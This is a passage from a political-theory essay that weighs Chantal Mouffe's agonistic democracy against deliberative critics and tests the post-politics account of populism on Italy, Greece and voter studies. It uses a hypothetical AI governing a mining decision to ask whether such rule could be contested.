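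The only remaining problem is the loss of practice, which is serious for Mouffe. No miner has had to hear out an asthma sufferer, persuade anyone, or build an alliance with the herders. If the median moves from 0.5 to 0.54 and the mine reopens, the winners have not had to face the people who lost. They also have less reason to protect an opposition, since no opposing party will take over the government after them. Mouffe would miss the exchange of reasons, as a deliberative democrat would, but also the experience of belonging to a side, losing, and remaining a citizen whom the winners recognize.

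There is some evidence that the practice can disappear while results improve. In *Agentic AI*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) used Mouffe's idea of the political to compare the histories of ad blockers, recommender systems, automated financial advisers and spam filters. They found that spam filtering made inboxes much better while there was a collapse in the organized capacity to challenge how companies govern spam.

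Their history of ad blocking shows more clearly still that people can lose the practice of contesting decisions even when those decisions are public. Volunteers maintained EasyList, a public list of rules for blocking advertisements. They argued over what belonged on it, and anyone who disagreed could copy the list and run a rival version. In 2017 an industry coalition that included Google published its own standards for acceptable advertising, and in 2019 Google's Chrome browser began enforcing them automatically. The standards were public, but the volunteers and consumer groups had no formal seat in the coalition, and it had no procedure for challenging its decisions.

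Contest also had drawbacks. About 90 per cent of EasyList's blocking rules went unused in typical browsing, and mistakes could persist for months. Gamba and colleagues also acknowledge other possible explanations, for example that spam filtering changed because better classifiers won an arms race. They studied organized groups, whereas Mouffe is concerned with how ordinary citizens come to regard their opponents. Most people are probably content never to argue about spam again, but a mine divides a town much more deeply, and its residents have to go on living together after the decision.

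## Does agonism need the agreement it rejects?

Mouffe's critics ask how people in a town split over its mine could become adversaries in her sense without the kind of agreement she says reason cannot produce.

### What adversaries already share

In 2007 the political theorist Andrew Knops accused Mouffe of relying on the consensus she rejects, and he defended the charge in *Integrating Agonism with Deliberation* (2012). Part of the charge is that she seems to be asking for the kind of agreement she says nobody can reach, because she gives everyone reasons to accept that no consensus could be both universal and rational. Philosophers call this a performative contradiction, because the act of making the claim conflicts with its content.

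This part of the charge probably does not defeat agonism, because Mouffe's claim is about conflicts over how to live together and need not itself be part of such a conflict. Similarly, Arrow gave a rational proof that no method of combining preferences can meet certain conditions, and his proof does not refute itself. Knops reports that Mouffe's defender Fuat Gürsözlü instead describes agonism as one more hegemonic project competing with the deliberative one. That avoids the contradiction, but it gives people who do not already share her view of democracy little reason to adopt it.

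Knops also argues that since some agreements are less partial than others, a least partial one must be conceivable, and that it would include everyone. The last claim does not follow, because the least partial agreement could still leave some people out. An agreement to fit the mine with filters might leave out fewer people than an agreement to close it or keep it as it is, but still leave out the herders, who want the land.

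The rest of the charge is harder to answer, because adversaries do have to agree on liberty and equality, and on each other's right to take part. Mouffe answers that this consensus is itself "conflictual". Hansen (2008), in *Radical or deliberative democracy?*, adds that nobody agrees to liberty and equality in a pure form, because everyone understands the words in some particular way. Boomsma (2018), in *The Pluralism of Agonistic Pluralism*, a master's thesis that defends Mouffe against several critics, borrows a distinction from Rawls to argue that adversaries share the concept of equality but have different conceptions of it.

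That works for the miners' and asthma sufferers' quarrel over what equality requires, but less well for standing. Suppose the miners win an election and decide that equality, properly interpreted, gives the vote only to people in paid work. Asthma sufferers too ill to work could hardly treat this as a rival interpretation to defeat at the next election, because they couldn't vote in it. So at least one part of the agreement has to mean much the same to everyone, namely that losers keep their vote and their right to speak and that winners can be voted out.

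Odzuck (2024), in *Die Herausforderung der Demokratie im digitalen Zeitalter*, makes a related objection by comparing democracy to boxing. A fight stays fair because a referee enforces its rules, but Mouffe leaves the rules in dispute and denies that an impartial referee exists. The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because sports federations argue about their rules and change them between seasons, and boxers often think the referee is biased. Boxers need rules that hold during the match and a referee they will obey, but they don't have to think either is perfect.

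Mouffe can therefore say that her consensus is incomplete and does not come from reasoning, but she cannot say that agonism needs no consensus. Her answer also shifts the problem to the gap that Jones found, since something other than argument must then bring people to accept their opponents' standing. *Understanding democratic conflicts* (2024) finds a possible explanation in the work of the sociologist Lewis Coser, who held that people who fight get to know each other and often settle on common rules. After twenty strikes, a union and a mining company might both accept that the pumps must keep running so the mine does not flood, though neither has persuaded the other about wages.

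On Boomsma's account, the political theorist Eva Erman argued in 2009 that even enemies cannot be in conflict unless they share some idea of what is at stake, and that they acquire this idea through deliberation. If so, Mouffe cannot distinguish adversaries from enemies by saying that only adversaries share a "common symbolic space". But two armies fighting over a well can understand what is at stake without sharing any principle for how to treat each other, and sharing such a principle is what distinguishes adversaries from enemies.

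Erman's other, more useful point is that conflicts change as people take part in them, so nobody can know beforehand that a particular conflict will prove irreconcilable. Mouffe could accept this, since she holds that antagonism is always possible, not that every conflict is permanent. But then she could not say in advance that reasoning will never settle the dispute over the mine.

### What deliberative democrats want from discussion

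Odzuck also thinks that Mouffe attacks a straw man. In her reading, deliberative democrats mainly want rulers to justify their decisions to people who are free and equal. This requires consensus at the start, because power needs justifying only if everyone already accepts that people are free and equal, but debate need not end in consensus. Odzuck quotes Rawls's remark that citizens benefit from debate even when they fail to agree, and a 2022 passage in which Habermas describes democracy as a flood of disagreements. He thought that caring about the truth makes people argue more fiercely.

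Suppose a council holds hearings on the mine for a year, answers the miners' objections in writing, and then closes the mine by nine votes to six. There is no consensus, but Odzuck could still call the process legitimate, because the miners received reasons they can assess and continue to dispute.

Mouffe could reply that Habermas still holds the ideal she criticizes. In the passage Odzuck quotes, Habermas still says that political discussion aims at agreement, and denies only that this makes it peaceful. Knops insists on the ideal too. He thinks deliberation would lose its rationale without the idea of a universal rational consensus, which people need to measure how far their actual agreements fall short. So Knops and Odzuck defend deliberative democracy with different accounts of what is central to it. Boomsma mentions a similar division among deliberative democrats, between "consensual"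 ones such as Habermas and "plural" ones who do not make consensus the aim. Mouffe's criticism applies to Habermas and Knops, but largely not to the pluralists.

Odzuck concedes that democracies need dissent as much as consensus, and that politicians harm democracy when they insist there is no alternative. Her remaining disagreement with Mouffe is about reason. She argues that citizens who regard arguments only as weapons have no basis for objecting when someone manipulates them.

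### Better and worse hegemonies

If every order rests on power and exclusion, then a parliament, a military government and an optimizing AI would all rest on them. Knops reports that another critic, Allyn Fives, concluded that Mouffe's theory gives no way to tell good political systems from bad ones. Laclau and Mouffe want people's differences to survive the pressure of a dominant order, but Liberal Currents' *Chantal Mouffe on Liberalism’s Compatibility With Democratic Politics* gives white identitarians and defenders of inherited rank as examples of groups that also claim respect for their differences.

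Mouffe can answer that some forms of power are more compatible with democratic values than others, a standard that comes from within the democratic tradition. Citizens can condemn a coup because it violates the liberty and equality their institutions are supposed to uphold, without first justifying those values to people who do not hold them. Hansen adds that democratic decisions can make their own exclusions visible, so that people can contest them. By that standard, a council that faces elections is better than an unelected general.

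This standard is usable, but it gives anyone who rejects liberty and equality no reason to accept them. Odzuck considers this flaw fatal, because citizens who see no rational basis for democratic values are unlikely to stick to them when passions run high. Knops believes deliberative democrats can supply that reason. Following Habermas, he argues that nobody can challenge the freedom to question without exercising it, so anyone who joins an argument has already accepted that freedom.

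But Knops's argument works best on people who have already agreed to talk to each other as equals, and they are not the people who most need convincing. A general who shuts down a parliament does not have to argue with anyone. A company director might value his own freedom to ask questions and still want the herders to keep quiet, which is selfish but not contradictory. Mouffe has no ultimate foundation for democracy, but her critics have not supplied one that would stop the general either.

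### Who decides that someone is an enemy

Someone has to judge who has rejected the conflictual consensus and so counts as an enemy. Mouffe says "there is no way to escape" the question of pluralism's limits, but she doesn't say who should answer it. *Understanding democratic conflicts*, which traces the word "conflict" through her main books, finds no threshold at which agonism turns into antagonism. Mouffe also dismisses "mere negotiations" in one book but says in another that liberal-democratic politics consists of constant negotiation.

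Suppose asthma campaigners block the road to the mine for a week. The company says the campaigners have rejected democracy, while the campaigners say they are acting on their interpretation of equality. If the councillors who support the mine get to decide who is right, they can turn their opponents into enemies by calling them that. The councillors would then have something like the power Schmitt gave his sovereign, on a local scale.

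According to Odzuck, Mouffe regards the line between legitimate and illegitimate positions as a political decision. The best defence of this view is that every democracy draws such a line, and officials who attribute it to a neutral principle are avoiding responsibility. That seems right, but it would not protect the campaigners. They would be safer if the line depended on conduct, such as using violence or refusing to leave office after losing, and if a court outside the council's control applied it. They would also need a way back into the contest. Mouffe's theory does not forbid such arrangements, but the judges would have to give reasons that both sides could assess, which is a large part of what deliberative democrats ask for.

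### How a contest ends

At some point the council has to decide about the mine. The political theorist John Dryzek complained in 2005 that Mouffe scorns consensus as a cover for power, although people need consensus to make decisions. Boomsma replies that Mouffe accepts consensus as long as people can contest it. Boomsma is right, but this leaves open how a council should choose when there is no consensus.

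Mouffe does have the beginnings of a rule, which is majority rule. Odzuck notes that Mouffe admires the writer Elias Canetti's description of parliament as warfare without killing, in which the side with fewer votes gives in. Odzuck objects that this reduces parliament to a test of strength and leaves out the debate. Majority rule is also incomplete, because in the earlier example of the three voters and the mine, every option lost to another by majority vote. The winner could then depend on the order in which the council takes the votes, and Mouffe gives adversaries no way to agree on the order.

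Deliberative democrats have much the same problem, because they also have to vote when discussion does not produce agreement. But they can tell the losers that the majority owed them reasons and provided those reasons, whereas Mouffe can tell them that they may win next time. That prospect is worth something to the miners but very little to herders who will never be more than a small minority.

### Contest in divided societies

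Dryzek made his complaint in *Deliberative Democracy in Divided Societies*, an article about places where groups hold identities that contradict each other. He agreed with Mouffe that democratic politics there has to turn enemies into adversaries, but he doubted that her kind of contest would achieve this. According to Boomsma, he thought Mouffe wants people's core identities to supply the passion, even though those identities have to be fluid for enemies to become adversaries. Boomsma replies that Mouffe regards identities as changeable and wants people to be passionate about democratic principles. This reply clarifies what Mouffe meant, but it doesn't establish whether heated contest makes groups more or less hostile, which depends on how people behave.

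The sociological work discussed in *Understanding democratic conflicts* supports both answers. Trials and elections can reduce hostility by giving each side a role to play, even if nobody changes their mind about the issue. But groups in conflict also tend to centralize, demand uniformity and drive out members who have doubts. Suppose ten union officials rate their hostility to the asthma campaigners from 0 to 10, and eight say 6 while two say 1. The average is 5. If the two moderates leave, it rises to 6, although nobody has become angrier. The campaigners now face a more hostile union, so they demand uniformity too, and the conflict escalates.

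Sociologists do not know precisely why groups centralize and demand uniformity more in some conflicts than in others, so Mouffe has not shown that heated contest calms divided societies, nor has Dryzek shown that it always inflames them. August and Westphal argue in *Theorizing democratic conflicts beyond agonism* that agonistic theories stress the importance of conflict but disregard its dynamics. This is a particular problem for Mouffe because she wants parties to offer a strong "we" for people to identify with, and building one may drive out the members most willing to treat opponents as adversaries rather than enemies. She could answer that suppressing a conflict is more dangerous than holding it in public, which may be true, but Dryzek did not propose suppressing it.

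Dryzek proposed to separate the argument from the decision. Groups would share power within the state, while citizens argued in a public sphere only loosely connected to it. He thought of these arguments as contests between "discourses", meaning shared ways of making sense of the world, such as market liberalism or sustainable development. A miner and a herder from opposed groups might find that they both care about sustainable development.

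Dryzek wanted these discussions to leave room for passion. People could use rhetoric, testimony, gossip and jokes as well as reasoned argument, as long as what they said could make others reflect, did not coerce anyone, and connected their own experience to some general principle. A herder could talk about his grandfather's grave, for example, if he linked it to the principle that nobody should dig up another family's dead without asking.

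The separation is attractive because people may find it easier to reconsider their views when nobody will win or lose a pasture at the end of the meeting. Boomsma objects that Dryzek does not show how his discourses would deal with the deepest differences, and that sustainable development is hardly a divisive example. And because the connection to the state is loose, the herders could win over most of the region and still lose their land in a bargain between party leaders.

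### Open to challenge, or impossible

Mouffe makes two claims against consensus. The weaker is that every agreement should stay open to challenge, because it may have left someone out. The stronger is that people could never reach a rational agreement on political ends without leaving someone out.

Many deliberative democrats already accept the weaker claim. Benhabib's conditions for discussion allow anyone to question the topic and the rules. Knops suggests treating any actual consensus as partial until people have tested it, which they can do by seeking out those whose reactions to it they did not predict. If a council expected the herders to welcome compensation and they refused it, the councillors would learn that they had misunderstood what the land meant to the herders. Yamamoto (2016), in *Beyond the Dichotomy of Agonism and Deliberation*, even calls the opposition between the two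 schools "counterfeit". That description fits the weaker claim well, but the schools do disagree about the stronger one.

Hansen argues for the stronger claim, drawing on Laclau and the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. To reach agreement by reasoning, people need standards for what makes one argument better than another. No authority beyond human practice supplies these standards, so people must at some point have chosen them over others without conclusive reasons. Hansen concludes that even a unanimous decision involves some force.

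However, people can pass over an alternative without coercing anyone. If everyone in the region preferred filters, they would have rejected closure, but perhaps without overruling anyone who wanted it. Hansen could reply that power had shaped their preferences. That is often true, but someone would have to show it for the agreement in question, and under the weaker claim they already have the right to try.

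As with Mouffe's argument from power, an objection to AI rule requires only the weaker claim. Suppose an AI found a jobs weight of 0.55 that every resident accepted on reflection. Ten years later there are new residents, doctors have linked the dust to a second disease, and some of those who agreed have changed their minds. If the AI has the authority to keep applying the old weight and nobody can reopen it, the residents are worse off than they would be under an elected council, even though the original agreement was rational and included everyone.

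If the stronger claim were true and no weight were rationally better than any other, the AI's choice would be no less rational than the council's. A critic would also need to argue that the people who live with a choice should be able to contest it.

One of Hansen's examples suggests that deliberative democrats need to add this too. The Danish theorist Jørn Loftager argued that what matters in a democracy is that the better argument wins, not that all citizens have equal influence on the decision. On that view, an AI that recognized better arguments more reliably than a parliament would seem to have a good claim to govern, though Loftager himself left decisions to elected politicians. Hansen objects that people will also disagree about which argument is better. This objection holds even if there is a right answer, as long as the residents could reasonably doubt that the AI had found it.

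## How government by consensus is said to produce populism

People obey many decisions they dislike, but Mouffe and several other writers give reasons to expect that residents who doubted that an AI had weighed jobs and health correctly would eventually revolt. These writers were explaining the rise of populism, politics that sets "the people" against "the establishment", and they blamed it on main parties that agreed too much.

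### From agreement to revolt

The post-politics thesis is a chain of causes:

1. The main parties converge on the same ends and compete only over who can manage them best.
2. Governments hand decisions to central banks, courts, treaty bodies and experts, which voters cannot dismiss.
3. Voters who want something else find no major party that offers it.
4. Their demands return as hostility toward people they see as immoral or foreign.
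5. New parties organize that hostility and claim to speak for the whole people.

Mouffe came closest to stating the whole argument. Her first target was the Third Way, the programme of Tony Blair, British prime minister from 1997 to 2007. Blair called it "not old left or new right" (quoted in The Nation's *How the Third Way Made Neoliberal Politics Seem Inevitable*). The sociologist Anthony Giddens, who supplied its theory, argued that a major dividing line between left and right had vanished along with socialism as a way to run an economy, according to Ethical Politics' *The Left/Right Divide and the Third Way*. He also wanted a "state without enemies". *Via dollaro$a*, a critique in the journal Radical Philosophy, objected that such talk played down obvious conflicts of material interest. In *The radical centre*, Mouffe (1998) likewise insisted that the conflict between left and right mattered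 more than ever. According to openDemocracy, she called Blair "a kind of Thatcher with a human face" that same year.

Chantal Mouffe recalled in Times Higher Education's *Chantal Mouffe* that she had been writing against a general "euphoria about consensus". Her book *On the Political* (2005) pointed to UKIP, then a small party that wanted Britain to leave the European Union. According to Times Higher Education, she warned that a "skilful demagogue" could take up the demands of voters whom the consensus had abandoned.

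Other writers explained particular steps in this argument. The British sociologist Colin Crouch argued in *Post-Democracy* (2004) that elections still change governments, but that professional campaigners choose the issues and politicians make policy in private with business. In *Ruling the Void* (2006), the Irish political scientist Peter Mair described voters withdrawing by abstaining, and party leaders retreating into the state until their parties become what he called appendages of it. Mair died in 2011 before finishing the book version, which Tribune's *How the Centre Killed Democracy* (2024) describes as mostly European in its detail and already somewhat dated when it appeared.

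The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek is the main source, besides Mouffe, for the claim that unmet demands return as hostility. In *The Ticklish Subject* (1999) he argued that when experts replace the clash of parties, excluded people have nowhere to present their grievances as injustices, and those grievances come back as racism. The geographer Erik Swyngedouw added in *Apocalypse Forever?* (2010) that a consensus can itself be populist. He thought climate policy united humanity against carbon dioxide as an outside enemy, so nobody had to ask who had gained from producing it.

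The step from unmet demands to hostility is the hardest to defend. If five residents want jobs weighted at 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, two parties competing for their votes both have reason to adopt 0.5, which would close the mine. Neither party then represents the two residents who want it open, but a third party could offer them 0.6 without blaming immigrants.

Mouffe argues that nation and ethnicity offer people a "we" when parties stop providing one. In *Demonising populists won't work*, Mouffe (2018) more cautiously attributes the success of right-wing populists to the fact that nobody offers the same voters a different vocabulary, which makes hostility to foreigners one of several possible outcomes. She adds that morally condemning these voters only strengthens their feeling against the establishment. She also blames a steep rise in inequality that has reached much of the middle class.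 This complicates the claim that consensus produces populism, because people may revolt against becoming poorer whether or not their parties agree.

### Italy under Monti, 2011 to 2013

In November 2011 Italy had to pay 5.19 percentage points more than Germany to borrow for ten years. A letter from the European Central Bank had set off the crisis that led the prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, to resign, according to Verso's *Draghi's government marks the paradoxical return of the bourgeois bloc*. His successor, Mario Monti, an economist and former European commissioner who had not stood for election, appointed a cabinet with no politicians. On 18 November the lower house backed him by 556 votes to 61, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Italian parliament votes in new technocrat government* (2011).

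*The Political Economy of Unmediated Democracy* (Culpepper 2014) describes what followed. Monti's emergency budget, "Save Italy", raised petrol tax by 25 per cent, restored the tax on people's main homes, raised the retirement age and stopped larger pensions from rising with prices. Earlier Italian governments of experts had negotiated such changes with the unions. Monti informed them but did not bargain, and his government conceded nothing when all three union confederations went on strike. By March the gap with Germany had fallen to 3.22 points. Culpepper calls this way of governing "unmediated democracy", meaning that no party or large social group actively supported the government, although parliament could still bring it down.

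Parliament did so in December 2012, when Berlusconi's party withdrew its support. In the election of 24 and 25 February 2013, Monti's new coalition won 10.56 per cent of the vote for the lower house. The Five Star Movement, which the comedian Beppe Grillo led against the whole political class, won 25.55 per cent (Deloy 2013, *The Parliamentary Elections lead to an ungovernable Italy*).

Italy clearly transferred decisions to experts. Shortly before Monti's appointment, Herman van Rompuy, the president of the European Council, said in Italy that the country needed "reforms, not elections". But voters only partly lacked an alternative. The centre-left, which narrowly came first with 29.54 per cent, promised to keep Monti's pension reform and not to lower taxes. Berlusconi, however, promised to refund the tax on homes, and his coalition won 29.18 per cent. Italians who hated austerity could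 therefore vote for an established party, and more people voted for Berlusconi's coalition than for Five Star.

There was also hostility, though it was more moral than ethnic. Grillo told crowds to send all the politicians home. VoxEU's *Professor Monti and the bubble* says that Grillo and Berlusconi also portrayed Monti as an agent of the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, which gave voters a foreign opponent, something his cabinet of professors had not done. The Northern League, an anti-immigration party and the only large one to oppose Monti from the start, lost about half its vote after a funding scandal.

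The thesis assumes that Italy's parties had converged, but on Culpepper's account they turned to Monti because their supporters were deadlocked. Large employers, unionized workers, small northern firms and southerners who relied on state spending each blocked changes that would cost them money. The parties went on defending these groups after voting for Monti. When he tried to open pharmacies, taxis and legal work to competition, Berlusconi's party resisted, and when he tried to make dismissals easier, the centre-left and the unions made him retreat. The 556 who voted for him seem to have been moved more by fear of the bond market than by agreement about what kind of country Italy should be.

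The Italian case cannot separate anger at experts from anger at economic losses either. Monti was popular when he took office. By the election, Italy had been in recession since the third quarter of 2011, and its economy had shrunk by 2.2 per cent in 2012. His government had also made a serious mistake in its pension reform, which made people who had retired early ineligible for a pension. Ministers put their number at 65,000, but the state social security agency later counted 390,000.

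### Greece, 2015

Convergence is easier to see in Greece. In November 2011 the two parties that had long alternated in power, the socialist PASOK and the conservative New Democracy, joined one cabinet under a former central banker. At the election of May 2012 their combined vote share fell from 77 to 32 per cent. Syriza, a party of the radical left, rose from under 5 to nearly 17 per cent, and Golden Dawn, a neo-Nazi party, entered parliament with 7 per cent. This looks very much like the proposed chain from consensus to populism, but the Greek economy was also collapsing, which may also explain the result.

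Syriza won the January 2015 election with 36.3 per cent of the vote, having promised to reverse austerity. When Greece's creditors offered further loans on terms the government disliked, Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras put the terms to a referendum. One of them would have ended the lower sales taxes on the Greek islands, and the government thought this could harm tourism (Fortune, 2015). On 5 July 61.3 per cent voted No (Smith, 2015, *Greece buys in to raise the stakes one last time*), but eight days later Tsipras accepted similar terms.

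He resigned on 20 August and asked voters to judge the agreement (Deloy, 2015, *General Election in Greece*). Syriza won again in September with 35.5 per cent, a result that "confounded expectations" (Tsatsanis and Teperoglou, 2016, *Realignment under Stress*), whereas the post-politics thesis would suggest a revolt. Golden Dawn received almost 9,000 fewer votes than in January, but its share rose from 6.3 to 7.0 per cent because turnout had dropped from 63.6 to 56.2 per cent. The Greeks who had given up on the alternative seem mostly to have stayed at home, which fits Mair's account of withdrawal better than Žižek's account of returning hostility.

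So Greece in 2015 shows voters losing control, but not the turn to ethnic hostility after the July agreement. It is also unclear whether voters had asked for something their government then refused. International Affairs at LSE's *Greek 22* describes Yes campaigners who chanted for staying in Europe and No campaigners who chanted against austerity, so the two sides were answering different questions. Tsipras said on the night that his mandate did "not call for a break with Europe", according to IBTimes UK's *Greek Referendum*. Someone who wanted both the euro and an end to austerity could vote No and still prefer the July agreement to leaving the euro. The lenders included governments that answered to their own voters, so the dispute was partly between electorates, not just between a people and its experts.

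### The single common interest

Caramani (2017) argues in *Will vs. Reason* that populism and technocracy share a premise, even though Grillo and Monti looked like opposites. Both assume that a society has one common interest that somebody can discover, but they differ over how to find it. If such an interest exists, a society doesn't need parties to represent different interests, and whoever knows the common interest should not have to bargain over it or let courts and procedures obstruct it.

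| | Populism | Technocracy | Party government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the common interest | The people's will, as the leader interprets it | Expert reasoning | Parties compete to define it |
| Why people trust those in charge | They are like us | They are not like us | They offered a programme and can lose office |
| View of opponents | Corrupt | Irrational | Legitimate |

If a miner objected to the closure of his mine, a populist leader would say that the company had paid him, and a technocrat would say that he had misread the data. Neither would accept that he had a different and legitimate idea of what the region should be. The populist's premise resembles that of the party Lefort describes, which claims that the people are one. Caramani, however, distinguishes populism from authoritarian rule because populism draws on a majority.

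Caramani compares ideal types, which real governments match only partly. Monti compromised with both sides over dismissals, and many central bankers pursue a goal that a parliament set. Caramani writes that technocrats do combine different interests but do not offer people competing ways of combining them. His argument can therefore still apply to an optimizing AI whose objective function includes jobs for the miners and clean air for the asthma sufferers as separate goals. Such an AI would fit his description closely if it published a single best policy, and less well if it offered several, each with its own weights.

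In *Populism and Technocracy*, the political theorists Chris Bickerton and Carlo Invernizzi Accetti reached a similar conclusion by comparing Ernesto Laclau, a defender of populism, with Pierre Rosanvallon, whom they read as a defender of technocracy. They found that both men were really criticizing party democracy, in which parties turn particular interests into rival views of the common good, and a decision is legitimate because it came out of fair competition and debate, not because it is true.

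If populists and technocrats have the same opponent, a movement can be both populist and technocratic. Five Star had campaigned against Monti's record, but in 2018 it joined the League (formerly the Northern League) in nominating a law professor, Giuseppe Conte, as prime minister. In *The Five Star Movement and the rise of techno-populist parties*, Bickerton (2018) argued that this was unsurprising because politicians appeal to both the people and expertise as the divide between left and right fades. He saw the same mixture in Emmanuel Macron's party in France and Ciudadanos in Spain. In 2021 Five Star supported a government under Mario Draghi, who had co-signed the European Central Bank's letter ten years earlier.

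### A competent government with no opponent

The thesis implies a prediction about AI that none of these writers made in this form: an AI that governed competently but gave the losers no opponent would provoke a revolt. Suppose an optimizing AI closes the mine, and average incomes and health in the region then improve for ten years. The miners have still lost, but they have nobody to vote against, and the region's good results make their complaint sound unreasonable to everyone else. If the AI governed badly, their neighbours would at least share a grievance with them. If the thesis is right, the miners will direct their anger at someone anyway, perhaps the herders whose land the closure spared or the foreign company that built the system.

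Neither Italy nor Greece is a test of this, because both governments presided over severe losses. Britain under Blair comes closer, since the economy grew steadily for his ten years in office. Turnout fell from 71 per cent in 1997 to 59 per cent in 2001, but UKIP won only about 2 per cent of the vote in 2005. It reached nearly 13 per cent in 2015, after a financial crisis, years of spending cuts and high immigration. Mouffe could say that the consensus had already made a populist revolt likely and the crisis only affected when it came. That may be true, but her theory is hard to refute if it allows any length of delay.

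The British case suggests instead that people will be apathetic while results are good and revolt when they turn bad. Mouffe's warning that technological fixes make people readier to accept authoritarian rule also suggests that acquiescence would come first. This pattern would still be a problem under an AI government. Italian voters could reject Monti fifteen months after he took office, and other parties were ready to replace him. If a region's parties had declined during ten good years under an AI, nobody would be prepared to take over.

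If people revolt mainly because they have become poorer, a competent AI could prevent a revolt by compensating the miners generously, but compensation would not be enough if people revolt because no one represents them.

Caramani's argument also implies that the rebels might not demand parties and elections. If they believe that the common interest is there to be discovered, they could say that an elite had corrupted the AI and that an honest AI would carry out the people's will. Such a movement would be both populist and technocratic, and if it won, it would replace one AI with another.

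### Left populism

Mouffe's remedy is a left-wing populism. She follows Laclau, her co-author on hegemony, for whom populists divide society into two camps and unite people with many different unmet demands against a common opponent. Who belongs to "the people" depends on how populists divide society. Right-wing populists exclude immigrants. A left populism would include them and treat as its adversary the forces that promote neoliberal globalization, by which Mouffe means freeing trade and finance from state control. In 2018 she cited Jean-Luc Mélenchon in France and Jeremy Corbyn in Britain, who she said had won voters back from the National Front and UKIP. Labour lost heavily under Corbyn the following year.

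Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti's criticism of Laclau applies to this remedy too. In Laclau's theory, one demand or group of demands comes to stand for the whole society. Opponents of the movement then look like opponents of the people, which is the fault Mouffe finds in consensus. The line between the movement and its opponents can also hide disagreements within the movement. Miners who want higher pay, asthma sufferers who want clean air and herders who want land could unite against the mining company. If they defeated it, they would still have to decide whether to close the mine.

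Mouffe can reply that a left populist party admits it is drawing a line between two sides, whereas a government of experts denies that there is one, and that the party treats its opponents as adversaries who keep their rights. Syriza, which she had praised as a successful left populism in LSE's *Five minutes with Chantal Mouffe*, gives her some support because it left office when it lost the 2019 election. But the idea of a people opposed to an oligarchy does not require a winning party to behave this way. The restraint comes from Mouffe's separate theory of adversaries, and a movement could adopt the populism without that theory.

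Invernizzi Accetti calls for more of the mediation between citizens and the state that populists and technocrats both bypass, and rejects the idea that the right "dose" of populism can balance technocracy (Invernizzi Accetti and Gordon-Farleigh, 2023, *Interview with Carlo Invernizzi Accetti*). Faced with an AI government, a left populist would rally everyone against the people who own and run it. Invernizzi Accetti's approach would favour several parties that weigh jobs, health and land differently, any of which could lose. The miners would have their own party without having to claim to speak for the whole people. But this would need citizens willing to join parties again, and Mair thought they had been leaving for decades.

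## What studies of voters and parties show about the backlash

The established parties have kept losing voters since Mair wrote. *Two years on* (Carbonell, Schaumann and Kocsis, 2026) found that mainstream parties were still losing ground, and anti-establishment forces still growing, two years after the 2024 European Parliament elections. According to the post-politics thesis, agreement between the main parties is to blame. Political scientists have tested parts of that explanation on large numbers of elections, though mostly one causal step at a time.

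### Leaving parties that have become alike

In *What explains mainstream party decline across Europe?*, Spoon and Klüver (2019) studied more than 100,000 individual votes, using post-election surveys from 30 elections in 16 western and eastern European countries between 2001 and 2013. For each election, they measured how far apart the mainstream parties' manifestos were on a left–right scale. The closer together the parties were, the more likely their voters were to switch to a party outside the mainstream. This held after they allowed for other differences between voters, parties and party systems.

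That supports the third link in the chain, in which voters who want something else find no major party that offers it. There is much less support for the fourth link, in which their unmet demands turn into hostility. Of the voters who switched, 36 per cent chose communist parties and 26 per cent green ones. Only 13 per cent chose nationalist parties, and 8 per cent chose Eurosceptic or special-issue parties. Most seem to have wanted more left-wing policies and found a party that offered them. But the data end in 2013, before the radical right entered Germany's national parliament or made its breakthrough in Spain.

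Spoon and Klüver counted the voters who left mainstream parties for challengers but not those who moved the other way. Cohen, Krause and Abou-Chadi, in *Comparative vote switching*, counted both, across 156 elections in 18 western European countries. They scored the distance between the main centre-left and centre-right parties on a scale from 0, for identical positions, to about 4. For each point the distance narrowed, mainstream parties lost an extra 0.86 per cent of the electorate to radical-left, green and radical-right challengers, but they also seem to have gained an extra 0.29 per cent from those challengers. That is a net loss of roughly six in every 1,000 eligible voters. Cohen and colleagues put the probability of a net loss at 87.5 per cent and advise some scepticism about whether convergence explains the mainstream parties' decline.

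The result is clearer for particular parties. When the main parties converged, the mainstream right lost votes to the radical right. The mainstream left lost more on average, but its losses did not depend on convergence. If Cohen and colleagues are right, the voters whom convergence sent to the radical right came mostly from conservative parties. That would fit poorly with Mouffe's argument, since her main example was a centre-left party that had moved towards the right.

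Grant and Tilley (2022), in *Why the left has more to lose from ideological convergence*, are closer to Mouffe's view. They looked at whether voters believe the parties have become alike, and argue that this belief weakens loyalty to mainstream parties and makes room for radical ones. The two results may be compatible, because Cohen and colleagues also found that convergence increased movement both into and out of social democratic parties. Voters who no longer feel loyal to a social democratic party might leave it at one election and return at the next, so loyalty could fall without the party's total vote falling.

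### When parties agree with each other but not with voters

Parties can converge on what most voters want or on something else. In the earlier example, five residents wanted the weight on jobs to be 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Two parties that both propose 0.5 have converged on the middle resident's view. If both propose 0.3, they have converged just as fully, but four of the five residents want a higher weight.

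European parties seem to be in something like the second position on cultural questions. Guenther (2026), in *Political Representation Gaps and Populism*, found that parliamentarians represent citizens' economic attitudes well but are about one standard deviation more liberal than the average voter on cultural matters. *Why Europe's Populist Surge Isn't Just Rage*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, reports that the surveys covered more than 27,000 citizens and 1,000 parliamentarians in 27 European countries, and says the cultural gap is as large as the one between socialists and conservatives. Guenther also found that right-wing populists fill this gap. That supports the last link in the chain, in which new parties organize voters whom the old ones neglected.

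It is less consistent with Mouffe's account of what those voters were missing. She blamed a neoliberal economic consensus, but Guenther found that parliamentarians and citizens agreed on economics. Mouffe could reply that decades of neoliberal hegemony had taught voters to expect little from economic policy, and a survey of what people currently want cannot rule that out.

Guenther and the economist Salvatore Nunnari then tested the gap's effect in an experiment during the weeks before Germany's February 2025 election, reported in *Do Political Representation Gaps Cause Populism?* (2025). They needed to change what voters believed about a party without lying to them. Many parliamentary candidates from the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), Germany's main centre-right party, had reported their views on immigration anonymously. The researchers drew different groups of these candidates and told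 each of the 5,040 participants the median answer in one group, chosen at random. Participants therefore received different but true information about the same party.

Participants who thought the CDU was further from the electorate's preference for stricter immigration policy were more likely to support the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a right-wing populist party. Each additional point of perceived distance, on an 11-point scale, raised AfD voting by about 7 percentage points, a large effect for a party that won 20.8 per cent of the vote. The perceived gap had widened by about 1.5 points during the 2015 refugee crisis.

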